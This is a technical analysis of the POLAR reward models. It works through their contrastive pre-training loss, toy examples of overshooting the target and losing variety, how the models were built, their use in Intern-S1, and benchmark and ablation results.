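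They get there by way of an average. Averaged over the target's outputs, the reward in the identity equals β · KL(π_target ‖ π_init), up to the constant. Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that a reward model can measure how far apart two policies are. They then define the divergence between the policy in training and the target as the discriminator's average score:

D(π, π_target) = E[ r(x, y, y_ref) ]

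where y comes from the policy in training and y_ref from the target.

The identity doesn't imply this formula. It relates the target to the initial policy, both of which are fixed, whereas D replaces the initial policy with the changing one. The identity also uses exact probabilities, while the discriminator takes only one sample from each policy. Finally, the average reward in the identity grows as the two policies move apart, as a divergence does, but the discriminator gives higher scores to policies that are more alike.

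The step is therefore an analogy. It may be a good one, but the identity doesn't guarantee that training on D leads to the target. Whether training reaches the target depends on which outputs score highly, and therefore on the loss used to train the discriminator.

### The pre-training loss

For each prompt, the researchers pick two different policies at random from the pool. One writes two outputs, which become the reference y_ref and the positive sample y⁺. The other writes one output, the negative sample y⁻. The network scores each sample against the reference, and training lowers

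−log σ( r(x, y⁺, y_ref) − r(x, y⁻, y_ref) )

This is the Bradley–Terry loss from preference training, except that the label records which model wrote each output instead of which output a labeller preferred, so no labeller is needed.

The loss depends on whether the same model wrote both outputs, not on their quality. Two bear stories by the same weak model count as a match even if both are clumsy. Pairing one of them with a good story by a different model counts as a mismatch. Some models in the pool tended to repeat themselves endlessly. Dou and colleagues shortened the repetition but left enough to preserve the habit, which helps to identify a model.

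To find the score that minimises the loss, suppose the network has a reference and two texts, u and v, and has to work out which of them shares the reference's author. In a pool of well over a hundred policies, like POLAR's, knowing who wrote the reference reveals almost nothing about who wrote the other text. The odds that u is the match are therefore

q(u) · m(v) to q(v) · m(u)

where m is the average probability of a text across the pool, and q is its probability under the policies likely to have written the reference. The best lead of u over v is the logarithm of these odds, so the best score for a single candidate is

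r(x, y, y_ref) = log( q(y | x, y_ref) / m(y|x) ) + c(x, y_ref)

To compute q, take each pool policy's probability of writing the candidate and weight it by the chance that this policy wrote the reference.

The result is familiar from contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from random ones. The closest case to POLAR's is in Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*. They trained a network to predict whether two half-documents came from the same document, and their formula for its optimal odds contains the same ratio, with topics in place of policies.

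Common outputs get little reward because of the denominator. If every model in the pool opens the bear story with "Once upon a time", q and m are equal for that opening, so it doesn't raise a candidate's score. An unusual turn of phrase can raise the score a lot if the reference's likely authors use it and other models rarely do.

As in preference training, the loss leaves a constant c undetermined, but here c can also differ from one reference to the next. With POLAR's loss, D therefore has no natural zero, and a score of −3 against one reference and −5 against another don't show which candidate is closer to its reference. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives the same kind of constant for a common contrastive loss. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) shows that a symmetric loss, which also compares different references for the same candidate,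 would leave only one constant for all pairs.

### A pool of two policies

To check the formula on a small example, suppose the pool contains only policy A, which answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, and policy B, which answers "yes" 20% of the time. The negative sample now always comes from the other policy, so the large-pool formula is only approximate, and counting the cases is simpler.

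Suppose the reference is "yes". The probability that A wrote it is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 0.818, which leaves 0.182 for B. The positive sample is "yes" and the negative sample is "no" with probability

0.818 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.182 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.593

The reverse happens with probability 0.147. In the remaining cases both samples are the same, so the network learns nothing from them. The loss is lowest when "yes" scores ln(0.593/0.147), about 1.39, higher than "no".

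| Reference | Probability that A wrote it | Positive "yes", negative "no" | Positive "no", negative "yes" | Best lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 82% | 0.593 | 0.147 | "yes" by 1.39 |
| "no" | 11% | 0.098 | 0.642 | "no" by 1.88 |

The lead is larger after "no" because "no" is stronger evidence of who the author is. It indicates B with 89% probability, while "yes" indicates A with 82%. If the network could identify the author with certainty, the lead would be 3.58 in both cases.

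The example also shows how a loss that ignores quality can still reward correctness. Suppose "yes" is the correct answer. A correct reference suggests a policy that is usually correct and would probably give the correct answer again, so the discriminator scores a correct candidate higher than a wrong one. But when the reference is wrong, it scores the wrong candidate higher, and by a wider margin.

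### Training past the target

Suppose a third policy is trained on the discriminator's score, with A as the target. Averaged over references drawn from A, "yes" scores higher by 0.9 × 1.39 − 0.1 × 1.88, or about 1.07. A policy that answers "yes" with probability p therefore earns an average reward of 1.07p plus a constant, which is highest at p = 1. Training without a KL penalty leads to a policy that always answers "yes", although the target does so only 90% of the time. By the measure D, that policy is closer to A than A is to itself, which is impossible under a true divergence.

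*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) gives an equation for how the odds between two outcomes change when training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. By that equation, the log odds of "yes" here grow at a rate of 2p(1 − p) × 1.07, where p is the probability that the policy answers "yes". The rate is 0.53 when p is 50% and 0.19 when p is 90%. Growth slows as the policy becomes more certain, but it does not stop when p reaches the target's own frequency of "yes".

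A KL penalty does stop it somewhere. The table shows where training ends for three initial policies.

| Initial share of "yes" | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 74% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With β = 0.5, a policy that starts from an even split happens to end very near the target. A policy that starts at 20% stops far short of the target, and one that already matches it overshoots to 99%. No single β is right for all three, and a real training run uses one β for thousands of prompts with different starting points. When there are only two possible answers, GRPO also removes the size of the lead by dividing by the group's standard deviation, so a lead of 0.1 produces the same advantages as a lead of 1.07.

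Overshooting can make the trained policy more reliable than the target when the target's usual answer is correct. If "yes" is the right answer, the target is right 90% of the time and the trained policy can be right every time. For the bear story, where many different outputs are good, rewarding resemblance to the target reduces variety.

### When the analogy becomes exact

A one-word reference reveals little about its author, but longer references reveal much more. Ten independent answers to similar questions, nine of them "yes", would make A about 95,000 times as likely as B to be the author. A story of several hundred words could be just as revealing. Once the reference identifies the target, q is simply the target's own distribution, and the best score in a large pool becomes

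log( π_target(y|x) / m(y|x) ) + c(x, y_ref)

This is the reward from the identity, with β at 1 and the pool's average in place of the initial policy. Suppose a large pool contains equal numbers of policies like A and policies like B, so that 55% of its answers are "yes". If the reference clearly comes from an A-like policy, the reward for "yes" is 2.00 higher than the reward for "no". With β at 1, a policy that starts out answering "yes" 55% of the time ends up doing so exactly 90% of the time.

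So the analogy that Dou and colleagues draw is exact under four conditions: the reference identifies its author, the author belongs to the pool, β is 1, and the initial policy behaves like the pool's average. Longer outputs make the first condition more likely to hold. The others are unlikely to hold in practice. Developers start from one model, often one that already follows instructions well and may be much closer to the target than the pool's average. In this example, a policy that starts at 90% ends at 98.5%.

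The target may also be outside the pool. In the POLAR training runs, the references came from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, none of which is in the pool. When the target is outside the pool, the formula doesn't include its probabilities, and q instead uses the pool policies most likely to generate the reference.

This can send training the wrong way. If the discriminator that learned only from A and B is used with references from a policy C, which answers "yes" 55% of the time, the average lead is 0.55 × 1.39 − 0.45 × 1.88, or about −0.08. Training would push the policy towards "no", although C answers "yes" more often. A large and varied pool makes such errors less likely. Dou and colleagues also argue that the network generalises to policies it has never seen. This is possible, but the loss doesn't determine how the network should generalise, so only experiments can show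 whether it does.

### What happens to variety

Suppose a target policy writes half its bear stories in rhyme and half in prose, while only 10% of the stories from the pool rhyme. Even if every reference identifies the target perfectly, a rhyming story scores ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 and a prose story scores ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. Without a penalty, the trained policy would write only in rhyme. It learns to exaggerate whatever sets the target apart from the pool.

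The penalty preserves variety only if β is large enough compared with the differences in reward. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of weak regularisation, a score difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring output by about 22,000. They also note that outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the initial policy. So if the discriminator scores two kinds of story equally, training doesn't adjust their proportions to match the target's.

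The limits of real networks can make this worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that mark each output as valid or invalid. The ideal policy for these rewards is varied and writes only valid outputs, but a network may be unable to represent it. Among the policies the network can represent, a small β favours those with the highest share of valid outputs, however far they are from the initial policy. The paper predicts that these policies tend to be narrow. With a discriminator's scores, even the ideal policy is narrow when β is small.

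A reward can avoid this by taking account of what the policy already writes. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, use a frozen copy of the model to turn each text into a vector of features φ. The reward for a sample y is

2 φ(y) · φ(y_ref) − 2 φ(y) · φ̄

where φ̄ is the mean feature vector of the policy's other samples for the same prompt. The first part rewards similarity to the reference, and the second lowers the reward of samples that resemble what the policy writes anyway. For the yes-or-no question, with one feature for each answer and references drawn from A, the average lead of "yes" is 4(0.9 − p). The lead is positive below 90% and negative above it, so training settles at the target's own frequency with no KL penalty at all. More generally, if the features are rich enough, minimising the underlying loss recovers the full distribution that the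 references come from.

Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming questions with reference solutions. They then measured cross-entropy on held-out solutions, which is lower when the model gives the reference code a higher probability. Training with this reward alone lowered cross-entropy from 0.338 to about 0.25, compared with 0.289 for supervised training on the same data. Reinforcement learning on unit tests raised it to 0.774. Unit tests reward correctness rather than resemblance to the reference, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the second part of the reward. It does show that reinforcement learning against references can bring a policy's whole distribution closer to that of the references. The discriminator's score has no term that ensures this.

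### Training on a single reference

The averages above assume that training draws many references for each prompt. With one fixed reference, training uses only one row of the two-policy table. If that reference is "yes", a policy that starts from an even split with β at 1 ends at 80% "yes". If it is "no", which happens for one prompt in ten, the policy ends at 13% "yes", so a single unlucky sample from the target can reverse the direction of training on that prompt.

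Over many prompts, some of these errors can cancel out. If the prompts are so similar that the policy treats them alike, it responds to the average lead of 1.07, as before. If it can tell them apart and trains on them for long enough, it can learn each prompt's own reference answer. With no penalty, it would then answer "yes" to nine tenths of the training prompts and "no" to the rest. The overall rate would match the target's 90%, but the answer to any one prompt would never vary.

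The reward used by Jelassi and colleagues doesn't remove this problem either. For one prompt with one fixed reference, their loss is zero when the features of the policy's outputs exactly match the reference's, so copying the reference minimizes it. They rely on training data in which references vary across many related prompts.

For longer outputs, scoring against a single reference rewards matching its exact wording. Dou and colleagues publish POLAR-7B's scores for several answers to the question of how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". The reference is a short sentence with the correct answer, three. POLAR-7B had already been trained on human rankings when it gave these scores, so the formula for the pre-training optimum doesn't strictly apply to them.

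| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.69 |
| Correct, reworded in one short sentence | −1.34 |
| Correct, with the letters counted out first | −6.48 |
| Same sentence as the reference, but with the answer two | −9.52 |

The model scores all three correct answers above the wrong one, even though the wrong one differs from the reference by a single character. But the copy of the reference scores 7.2 points higher than the correct answer that counts the letters, more than twice that answer's lead over the wrong one. With β at 1, training on this reference would multiply the odds of the copy over the counting answer by about 1,300, although both are correct.

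## How the POLAR reward models are built

Dou and colleagues built POLAR in two sizes, with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. Pre-training for the 7B model used 3.6 trillion tokens of machine-written text and needed no human labels. The much smaller second round of training used human rankings for 150,000 prompts and took about half an hour.

### Text from 184 policies

The researchers made the pre-training prompts from documents in the kind of corpus that language models learn from, so few are questions or instructions. They kept an opening of random length, between 1 and 1,024 tokens, from each document and had models from the pool continue it for up to 4,096 tokens. One model wrote two continuations of each opening and another wrote one, as the pre-training loss requires. At this ratio, 3.6 trillion tokens would cover about 290 million openings even if every continuation ran to its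 maximum length.

The pool contains 184 policies. Of these, 131 are base models, trained only to predict text, and they generated 3.56 trillion of the pre-training tokens. The other 53 are chat models, which generated 0.04 trillion tokens, about 1% of the total, in response to instructions. POLAR is eventually used to score answers to instructions, so nearly all its pre-training text is of a different kind from the text it will score.

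The base models are also less varied than a total of 131 would suggest, because 78 of them are snapshots of a single model, InternLM3-8B, from different points in its training. The other 53 are separate finished models from families such as Llama, Qwen, Yi and Gemma. If the researchers drew base policies with equal probability, both policies were InternLM3-8B snapshots in about 35% of the examples. Neighbouring snapshots probably write almost alike, so telling them apart would be close to guessing. An early and a late snapshot differ mainly in how well they write, so training on such pairs may make the discriminator's scores partly reflect quality, even though the labels record only authorship. The snapshots also shift the pool's average, against which the ideal pre-training score measures every candidate, towards InternLM3-8B's typical output.

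Sampling temperature controls how closely a model sticks to its most probable tokens. Low temperatures gave too little contrast between policies, and high ones misrepresented each policy. This is probably because different models fall back on the same stock phrases at low temperatures, while the randomness at high temperatures obscures their habits. The researchers chose a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, but limited each choice to the 50 most probable tokens and to the smallest set of tokens that covers 90% of the probability. The discriminator therefore learned to recognise slightly restricted versions of the policies, without their rarest phrasings.

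### One sequence in, one number out

POLAR starts from a pre-trained InternLM2.5 language model, which is then trained to compare a candidate output with a reference. Its input is a single sequence of the prompt, the reference and the candidate, joined by special markers and ending with a reward marker. A linear layer turns the network's internal state at the reward marker into the score.

In this type of network, each position can use information from everything before it, so the final position can reflect details of both texts, including a single digit that differs between them. A method that encoded each text as a separate vector and then measured the distance between the vectors could easily miss such a difference.

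The design doesn't treat the two texts symmetrically, so swapping the reference and the candidate can change the score. It also doesn't give every exact copy of the reference the same score. In examples POLAR's developers published, such copies score 0.69, 0.47, 0.05 and −0.57. By contrast, the pairwise model that Xu and colleagues built gives exactly 0.5 to any answer compared with itself.

Pre-training accounts for almost the entire cost of training the reward model:

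| | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | 0.94 trillion tokens | 3.6 trillion tokens |
| Pre-training hardware | 320 Nvidia H800 GPUs for 57 hours | 912 H800 GPUs for 175 hours |
| Pre-training GPU-hours | 18,240 | 159,600 |
| GPU-hours for the ranking round | About 4 | About 8 |

These figures exclude the compute used to generate the pre-training text, which required sampling trillions of tokens from models with up to 72 billion parameters. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that preparing such data probably takes considerably more resources than preparing data for an ordinary language model. One of their reinforcement learning runs on a policy of 7 or 8 billion parameters took about 1,500 GPU-hours, and pre-training POLAR-7B took as much compute as roughly 100 such runs. That is worthwhile only if many runs use the resulting model. The researchers have released the weights,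 so other developers don't have to repeat the pre-training.

### Training on ranked outputs

After pre-training, the score reflects who probably wrote a text, which is not what users care about. The ranking round adjusts the score to match what people prefer.

Most of its prompts come from two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and a smaller number come from real users. The public datasets already had two outputs for each prompt. The researchers generated another with GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, and company staff ranked all three by preference and by how well they followed the instructions. The best output then serves as the reference, and training lowers

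−log σ( r(x, y_middle, y_best) − r(x, y_worst, y_best) )

so that the middle output scores higher than the worst one.

This is equation 8 in the paper, but the appendix describes the data differently. There, the best and middle outputs form the positive pair, and the middle and worst outputs form the negative pair. Taken literally, this means the two scores in the loss have different references. Anything that depends only on the prompt and the reference cancels out in equation 8 but would remain in the appendix's version, so the model could lower its loss by giving higher scores whenever the reference is good.

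The researchers probably used Equation 8. The fine-tuning format in *POLAR*, InternLM's public code repository for the project, has one reference, one chosen output and one rejected output for each prompt. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a later model from the same laboratory, also describes the data as 150,000 preference pairs with references.

The paper is also inconsistent about where the ranked outputs come from. In the main text, the same policy writes all three, and the human ranking substitutes for a difference between policies. According to the appendix, the researchers added an output from one of four strong models to two outputs from a public dataset. If the added output usually ranked first, most references in this round came from the four models that later supplied the references for reinforcement learning.

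Dou and colleagues present the small number of labels as an advantage. They compare POLAR's 150,000 labelled prompts with about 15 million labelled samples for WorldPM-72B and 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B, two preference reward models from other groups. But elsewhere in the paper they say Skywork-Reward-8B was trained on 80,000 pairs, about half of POLAR's number. WorldPM's pairs came almost entirely from public forums, so their number is also a poor guide to what hired labellers would cost.

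### How human preference comes back in

Dou and colleagues call POLAR's pre-training "criterion-agnostic" because it does not require anyone to define a good answer. The finished model is not criterion-agnostic, because the ranking round is ordinary preference training with a reference added to the input. The researchers describe the purpose of that round as matching human criteria.

The ranking loss doesn't force the model to use the reference. A network that ignored the reference and scored better answers higher, as the reward model of Ouyang and colleagues does, could in principle fit the rankings just as well, because each prompt has only one reference and one correct order for the other two outputs. The model would need the reference only if the same two candidates, such as the plain and lyrical bear stories, appeared with different references and opposite labels, and ranking three outputs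 once doesn't produce such cases.

The finished model uses the reference, as its published scores show. But its scores probably reflect both resemblance to the reference and general preferences learned from the rankings, and the training method gives no way to separate the two.

The rankings are useful because they teach the model which similarities between texts matter. Pre-training gives weight to whatever identifies an author, and habits of wording or layout may do that better than facts. Suppose the worst of three outputs is almost a copy of the best but has a wrong number, while the middle one is correct and worded differently. Training on this ranking teaches the model to give the wrong number more weight than the difference in wording.

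Because the ranking round requires so few resources, developers can replace it with their own. The laboratory released *POLAR-7B-Base*, the checkpoint from before this round, for users who want to fine-tune it on other preferences. The claim that POLAR is free of a fixed criterion fits this version best.

### What the "strawberry" scores reward

The developers have published POLAR-7B's scores for two versions of the strawberry letter-counting test, with nearly the same candidates in both. The reference is one short sentence in the version by Dou and colleagues, while the reference in InternLM's version also lists the letters.

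| Candidate | Score with the short reference | Score with the longer reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Short and correct, but not a copy | −1.34 | −6.71 |
| Goes through the letters, all correct | −6.48 | −2.01 |
| Miscounts the letters, but ends with three | −9.29 | −7.11 |
| Counts correctly, but ends with two | −9.56 | −7.13 |
| Miscounts the letters and ends with two | −10.94 | −8.47 |
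| Short and wrong | −9.52 | −10.82 |

With either reference, every fully correct answer scores higher than every answer with a mistake. The score also depends on more than the final number. With the short reference, an answer that miscounts the letters but still reaches the correct total of three scores only 0.23 higher than the short wrong answer, whereas a rule that checked only the final number would give it full marks.

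An answer's form affects its score about as much as its correctness does. The short correct answer scores 5.1 points higher than the one that goes through the letters when the reference is short, but 4.7 points lower when the reference is longer. Both answers are right, so the reversal comes from the form of the reference. With the longer reference, the short correct answer also loses most of its lead over wrong answers, scoring only 0.43 points higher than one that counts the letters properly but gives the wrong total.

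Suppose that during training a policy produces the six candidates other than the copy as one group, and GRPO scores them against the longer reference. The correct answer that goes through the letters gets an advantage of 1.91, and the short correct answer gets 0.13. The two answers with a single mistake get −0.02 and −0.04. Training would strongly push the policy to show its counting, but would only weakly favor a short correct answer over a longer one with a mistake. A developer may want this, but has to choose the form of the reference as carefully as its content.

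### An open-ended example

The prompt in the other published example is a request for one short, witty sentence summarising the first book of *Dune*. The reference is a joke that the hero's new life is a beach without an ocean.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.47 |
| Different joke, comparing the book to *Game of Thrones* | −6.92 |
| Nearly the reference, but with magic and wizards in place of spice and sandworms | −7.71 |
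| Witty but too long | −8.43 |
| Short but not witty | −8.65 |
| Short and witty, but draws on several books in the series | −10.36 |

The different joke ranks just below the copy, although it shares almost no wording with the reference. The other candidate that shares the most wording scores lower than the joke because its facts are wrong. This is good evidence that the model measures more than word overlap.

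The gaps between the scores are less reassuring. Dou and colleagues consider the different joke a good answer, but it scores 7.4 points lower than the copy and only 0.8 higher than the version with the wrong facts. With β at 1, training on these scores would multiply the odds of the copy against the different joke by about 1,600, and the odds of the different joke against the version with the wrong facts by only 2.2. A policy will rarely produce an exact copy, so the larger gap may seldom occur in a real group of samples. But it shows that an acceptable answer can score far below the maximum on a task with many acceptable answers.

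The developers chose these examples to showcase the model, and a handful of candidates is too few to show how often it ranks outputs correctly. The examples also don't show which round of training made the model sensitive to a wrong digit or a misplaced wizard. The page for *POLAR-7B-Base* lists the same scores, but they come from the finished POLAR-7B.

### References for 1.25 million prompts

To train policies with POLAR, Dou and colleagues collected 1.25 million prompts that were not used in the ranking round, mostly from the same public datasets. For each prompt, they had GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, chosen at random, write a single reference. No human took part in this step, but human judgement enters through the ranking round and whatever preferences were used to train the four models.

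The target policy in these runs is therefore a mixture of four models. The policy in training receives only the prompt, with no indication of which model generated the reference, so it can't adapt its style to that model. Across many prompts, it can learn what the four models have in common, or move towards a style that scores reasonably well against all of them.

The training loop is standard PPO, with one pass through the data and the stored reference as an extra input to the reward model. InternLM also provides code for running POLAR on a separate server with VERL, an open-source library for reinforcement learning. The reference goes into the data field named "ground truth", which would hold the correct answer if a verifier were used. This makes it easy to switch from a verifier to POLAR, but the name is misleading for a task like the bear story, where the reference is only one of many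 good answers.

### Intern-S1 and its successors

Shanghai AI Laboratory soon used POLAR to train a much larger model. *Intern-S1* describes a system for scientific work that handles text, images and measurements. The model has 241 billion parameters, of which 28 billion are active at a time, and its reinforcement learning covered more than 1,000 kinds of task at once. Where the team could check an answer, the reward came from rules, a verifier model or feedback from a simulated environment. For chat, creative writing and other open-ended requests, POLAR-7B provided the main reward. Each prompt again had one reference from a randomly chosen strong model.

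Intern-S1 reasons at length before it answers, and the team gave POLAR only the text after the reasoning. Judging by the strawberry scores, this was probably a good choice, because a correct output can lose several points for showing its working when the reference contains only an answer. The drawback is that POLAR doesn't penalize faulty reasoning as long as the final answer reads well.

The team also used POLAR's scores in an unusual training algorithm. The policy wrote eight outputs for each prompt, and the training code sorted them by the sign of their advantage. The policy learned to imitate outputs with a positive advantage through the same loss as supervised fine-tuning. The rest went into a policy-gradient loss, which makes them less likely. The team chose this algorithm because PPO and GRPO use token probabilities to clip updates, and small numerical differences between the text-generation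 and training software make those probabilities unreliable in a model of this type.

This split discards much of the information in POLAR's scores. With the longer reference, the six strawberry answers have a mean score of −7.04. If the advantage is the score minus this mean, only the two fully correct answers have positive advantages. Under GRPO, one had an advantage nearly 15 times as large as the other. Here, both count equally as examples to imitate, so training puts much less pressure on the policy to copy the form of the reference.

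When every output is poor, the same rule still trains the policy to imitate those that score above the mean, and at least one will unless all eight scores are equal. For tasks with checkable answers, the team discarded groups in which every output was wrong. Open-ended prompts are harder to filter because POLAR's scores have no fixed level that marks an answer as bad.

The training objective limits how far the policy moves from its own recent version on about a fifth of the tokens. This restraint is weaker than a KL penalty towards the initial policy, which the objective also lacks, so the formula for the KL-penalised optimum doesn't describe the policy this training produces. The run lasted 600 steps, and the team averaged the weights of several of the best checkpoints.

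Intern-S1 shows that POLAR can work as one part of a very large training run, but gives little evidence of how much POLAR contributed. The team tested its data filter and its method for keeping outputs varied, but published no comparison with a different reward model for open-ended tasks. POLAR supplied the reward for chat and creative writing, and none of the 17 benchmarks in the main results measures either. Dou and several other POLAR researchers also worked on Intern-S1, so this is not independent adoption.

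It is unclear whether later Intern models kept POLAR. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), which describes a successor with a trillion parameters, does not cite it. The paper's discussion of reinforcement learning covers numerical precision and the training loss, and mentions a reward for each output without naming the model that produces it. The new loss no longer divides outputs by sign. It multiplies each output's update by that output's reward minus the mean reward of the other outputs, so the size of POLAR's scores matters again if POLAR still supplies some of the rewards.

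*Intern S2 Preview 397B*, the page for a more recent model, describes joint reinforcement learning on scientific tasks in more than 20 fields and agent training in sandboxed environments. Automatic checks can often provide the reward for these tasks, so it is unclear from this description whether POLAR still scores the open-ended answers.

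## How well POLAR works, and which parts do the work

Dou and colleagues measured how often POLAR's scores agree with human rankings, and they used it to train four language models. On average, it did better than ordinary reward models in both tests. They also ran ablations, in which they rebuilt the reward model without some of its parts. The results suggest that access to a reference accounts for nearly all of the gain in agreement with human rankings. The pre-training adds little to that agreement, but it clearly helps when the reward model is used to train a language model.

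### Ranking two answers with the best one in view

The ranking test uses a benchmark from *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) that covers 49 kinds of real-world request. Six of the benchmark's creators also worked on POLAR. Dou and colleagues adapted the benchmark by using the top-ranked output for each of 3,162 questions as the reference. The reward model then has to score the second-ranked output above the third, so guessing would succeed half the time. They also added a smaller set of real user queries and had their own annotators rank the outputs.

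According to the paper's abstract, POLAR-7B ranked 81.0% of pairs correctly on questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), compared with 54.8% for the best ordinary reward model. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%.

These are two of twelve categories, and both seem to be small. Every reward model's STEM score corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 84, and the creative writing scores fit a total of 76. POLAR-7B therefore probably got 68 STEM pairs right, and the best baseline 46. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it could easily explain a gap of five or six points in a category this size.

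The ordinary reward models were tested twice, once without the reference and once with it in the prompt. In that prompt, a user supplies a "desired output" and asks the assistant for its own response, which the reward model then scores. Adding the reference usually didn't help. Skywork-Reward-27B averaged 72.4% without it and 70.6% with it. InternLM2-Reward-20B improved on STEM, from 52.4% to 60.7%, which is higher than the 54.8% in the abstract. Dou and colleagues say they used each baseline's better setting. They presumably chose it by overall average, since InternLM2-Reward-20B's average fell from 66.7% to 64.5% with the reference.

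None of these models had learned to use a reference, so their results don't show how much a reference helps a model that has learned to use one.

### What the reference adds to the ranking test

A set of comparisons in the paper's appendix is a better guide. The last column below is the unweighted mean of the twelve category scores. It differs from the published average, which apparently gives more weight to categories with more questions.

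| Scorer | Uses the reference | STEM | Creative writing | Published average | Mean of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-7B | Yes | 81.0% | 85.5% | 76.3% | 74.8% |
| POLAR-1.8B | Yes | 79.8% | 85.5% | 74.0% | 74.8% |
| 7B model trained on the rankings only | Yes | 77.4% | 86.8% | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| 7B model trained on the same rankings, without references | No | 54.8% | 65.8% | 70.8% | 64.4% |
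| Skywork-Reward-27B | No | 54.8% | 56.6% | 72.4% | 66.5% |
| Embedding similarity | Yes | 72.9% | 78.1% | 65.5% | 65.0% |
| POLAR-1.8B before the ranking round | Yes | 66.7% | 64.5% | 66.3% | 68.3% |

The third and fourth rows isolate the effect of the reference. Both models start from the same language model and are trained on the same human rankings, but only one uses references. That model scores 5.7 points higher on average and 22.6 points higher on STEM. Adding POLAR's pre-training then lowers the average by 0.2 points. At 1.8 billion parameters, references add 9.3 points and pre-training adds 1.4.

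Given a good reference solution to a physics problem, a reward model can look for the candidate that reaches the same result, whereas an ordinary reward model has to work out which candidate is right. It is less clear why a reference helps with creative writing, where there is no single right answer. Perhaps the best two outputs often share a length, a format or an interpretation of the request that the third lacks.

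Even a crude comparison captures much of this benefit. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and the embedding baseline scores a candidate by how similar its vector is to the reference's. Dou and colleagues used a general-purpose model from OpenAI that had no training as a reward model. It still closes about 70% of the gap between the best ordinary reward model and POLAR-7B in each of the two headline categories. (Its percentages don't fit totals of 84 and 76, so it may have been run on slightly different questions.)

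Embedding similarity does much worse on following instructions (50.0%) and coding (47.1%), where it is no better than guessing. A bear story twice the requested length still has the same subject, and a program with one wrong character has nearly the same embedding as the correct one. POLAR-1.8B's average is 8.5 points higher than embedding similarity's, so it has learned finer distinctions than general similarity.

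It learned many of them in the ranking round. Before that round, POLAR-1.8B averaged 66.3%, close to embedding similarity overall but well below it in both headline categories. That average is still respectable for a model not yet trained on human judgements, because InternLM2-Reward-20B, trained on more than 2.4 million preference samples, reached only 66.7% without a reference. But recognising authorship isn't enough to make a reward model good at predicting what people prefer.

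The overall lead over ordinary reward models also depends on how the categories are averaged. POLAR-1.8B leads Skywork-Reward-27B by 1.6 points on the published average, but by 8.3 points if every category counts equally. Skywork does better on harmlessness and standard language-processing tasks, while POLAR leads by wide margins on STEM, creative writing and factual questions, two of which are highlighted in the abstract. A reference therefore seems to help more with some kinds of request than others.

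### Training four policies

For the second test, Dou and colleagues trained four open models with PPO and evaluated them on 20 benchmarks. POLAR scored each output against a stored reference from one of four strong models. The researchers again tried including the references in the ordinary reward models' prompts, but these reward models always trained better policies without them, so the published comparison uses the runs without references. Each result averages several random seeds.

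WorldPM-72B was the strongest ordinary reward model for every policy. It comes from the developers of Qwen and has ten times as many parameters as POLAR-7B.

| Policy | Before training | With WorldPM-72B | With POLAR-1.8B | With POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
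| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

POLAR-7B beats WorldPM-72B by between 2.1 and 6.7 points. It also avoids a common problem with training on a reward model, where a policy gets better at chat but worse at other tasks. For example, training with InternLM2-Reward-7B raised Qwen2.5-7B's general chat score by 5.5 points but lowered its coding score by 6.4 and its knowledge score by 6.7, leaving its overall average unchanged. The benchmarks fall into six groups, and POLAR-7B was the only reward model in the comparison that raised the average of every group for all four policies.

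The overall averages need care because the benchmarks use different scales. MT-Bench and AlignBench use a 10-point scale, so even a large improvement on either barely changes an average made up mostly of percentages. Scores on three other chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, can change by tens of points, and these three account for 59% of Llama's gain with POLAR-7B. The mean gain is 4.3 points on the other 17 benchmarks, compared with 9.0 on all 20.

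Language models judge the answers in these three chat benchmarks, and they may favour the style of the strong models that wrote the references. Some of the other gains may also reflect presentation. Llama's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, rose by 21 points with POLAR-7B, and it also rose with every other reward model. This suggests that the original policy could often answer correctly but didn't give the answer in the expected form. But on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short narratives, Llama's score fell from 60.7% to 50.7%.

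### Dividing up the gain

Dou and colleagues ran ablations with InternLM3-8B to measure how much each part of POLAR contributed to training. They repeated the run with an ordinary reward model trained on POLAR's human rankings, and again with a version that also takes references as input but skips POLAR's pre-training.

| Reward model used to train InternLM3-8B | 1.8B version | 7B version |
|---|---|---|
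| None (the policy before training) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Human rankings only | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Human rankings and references | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Human rankings, references and pre-training (POLAR) | 62.60 | 63.18 |

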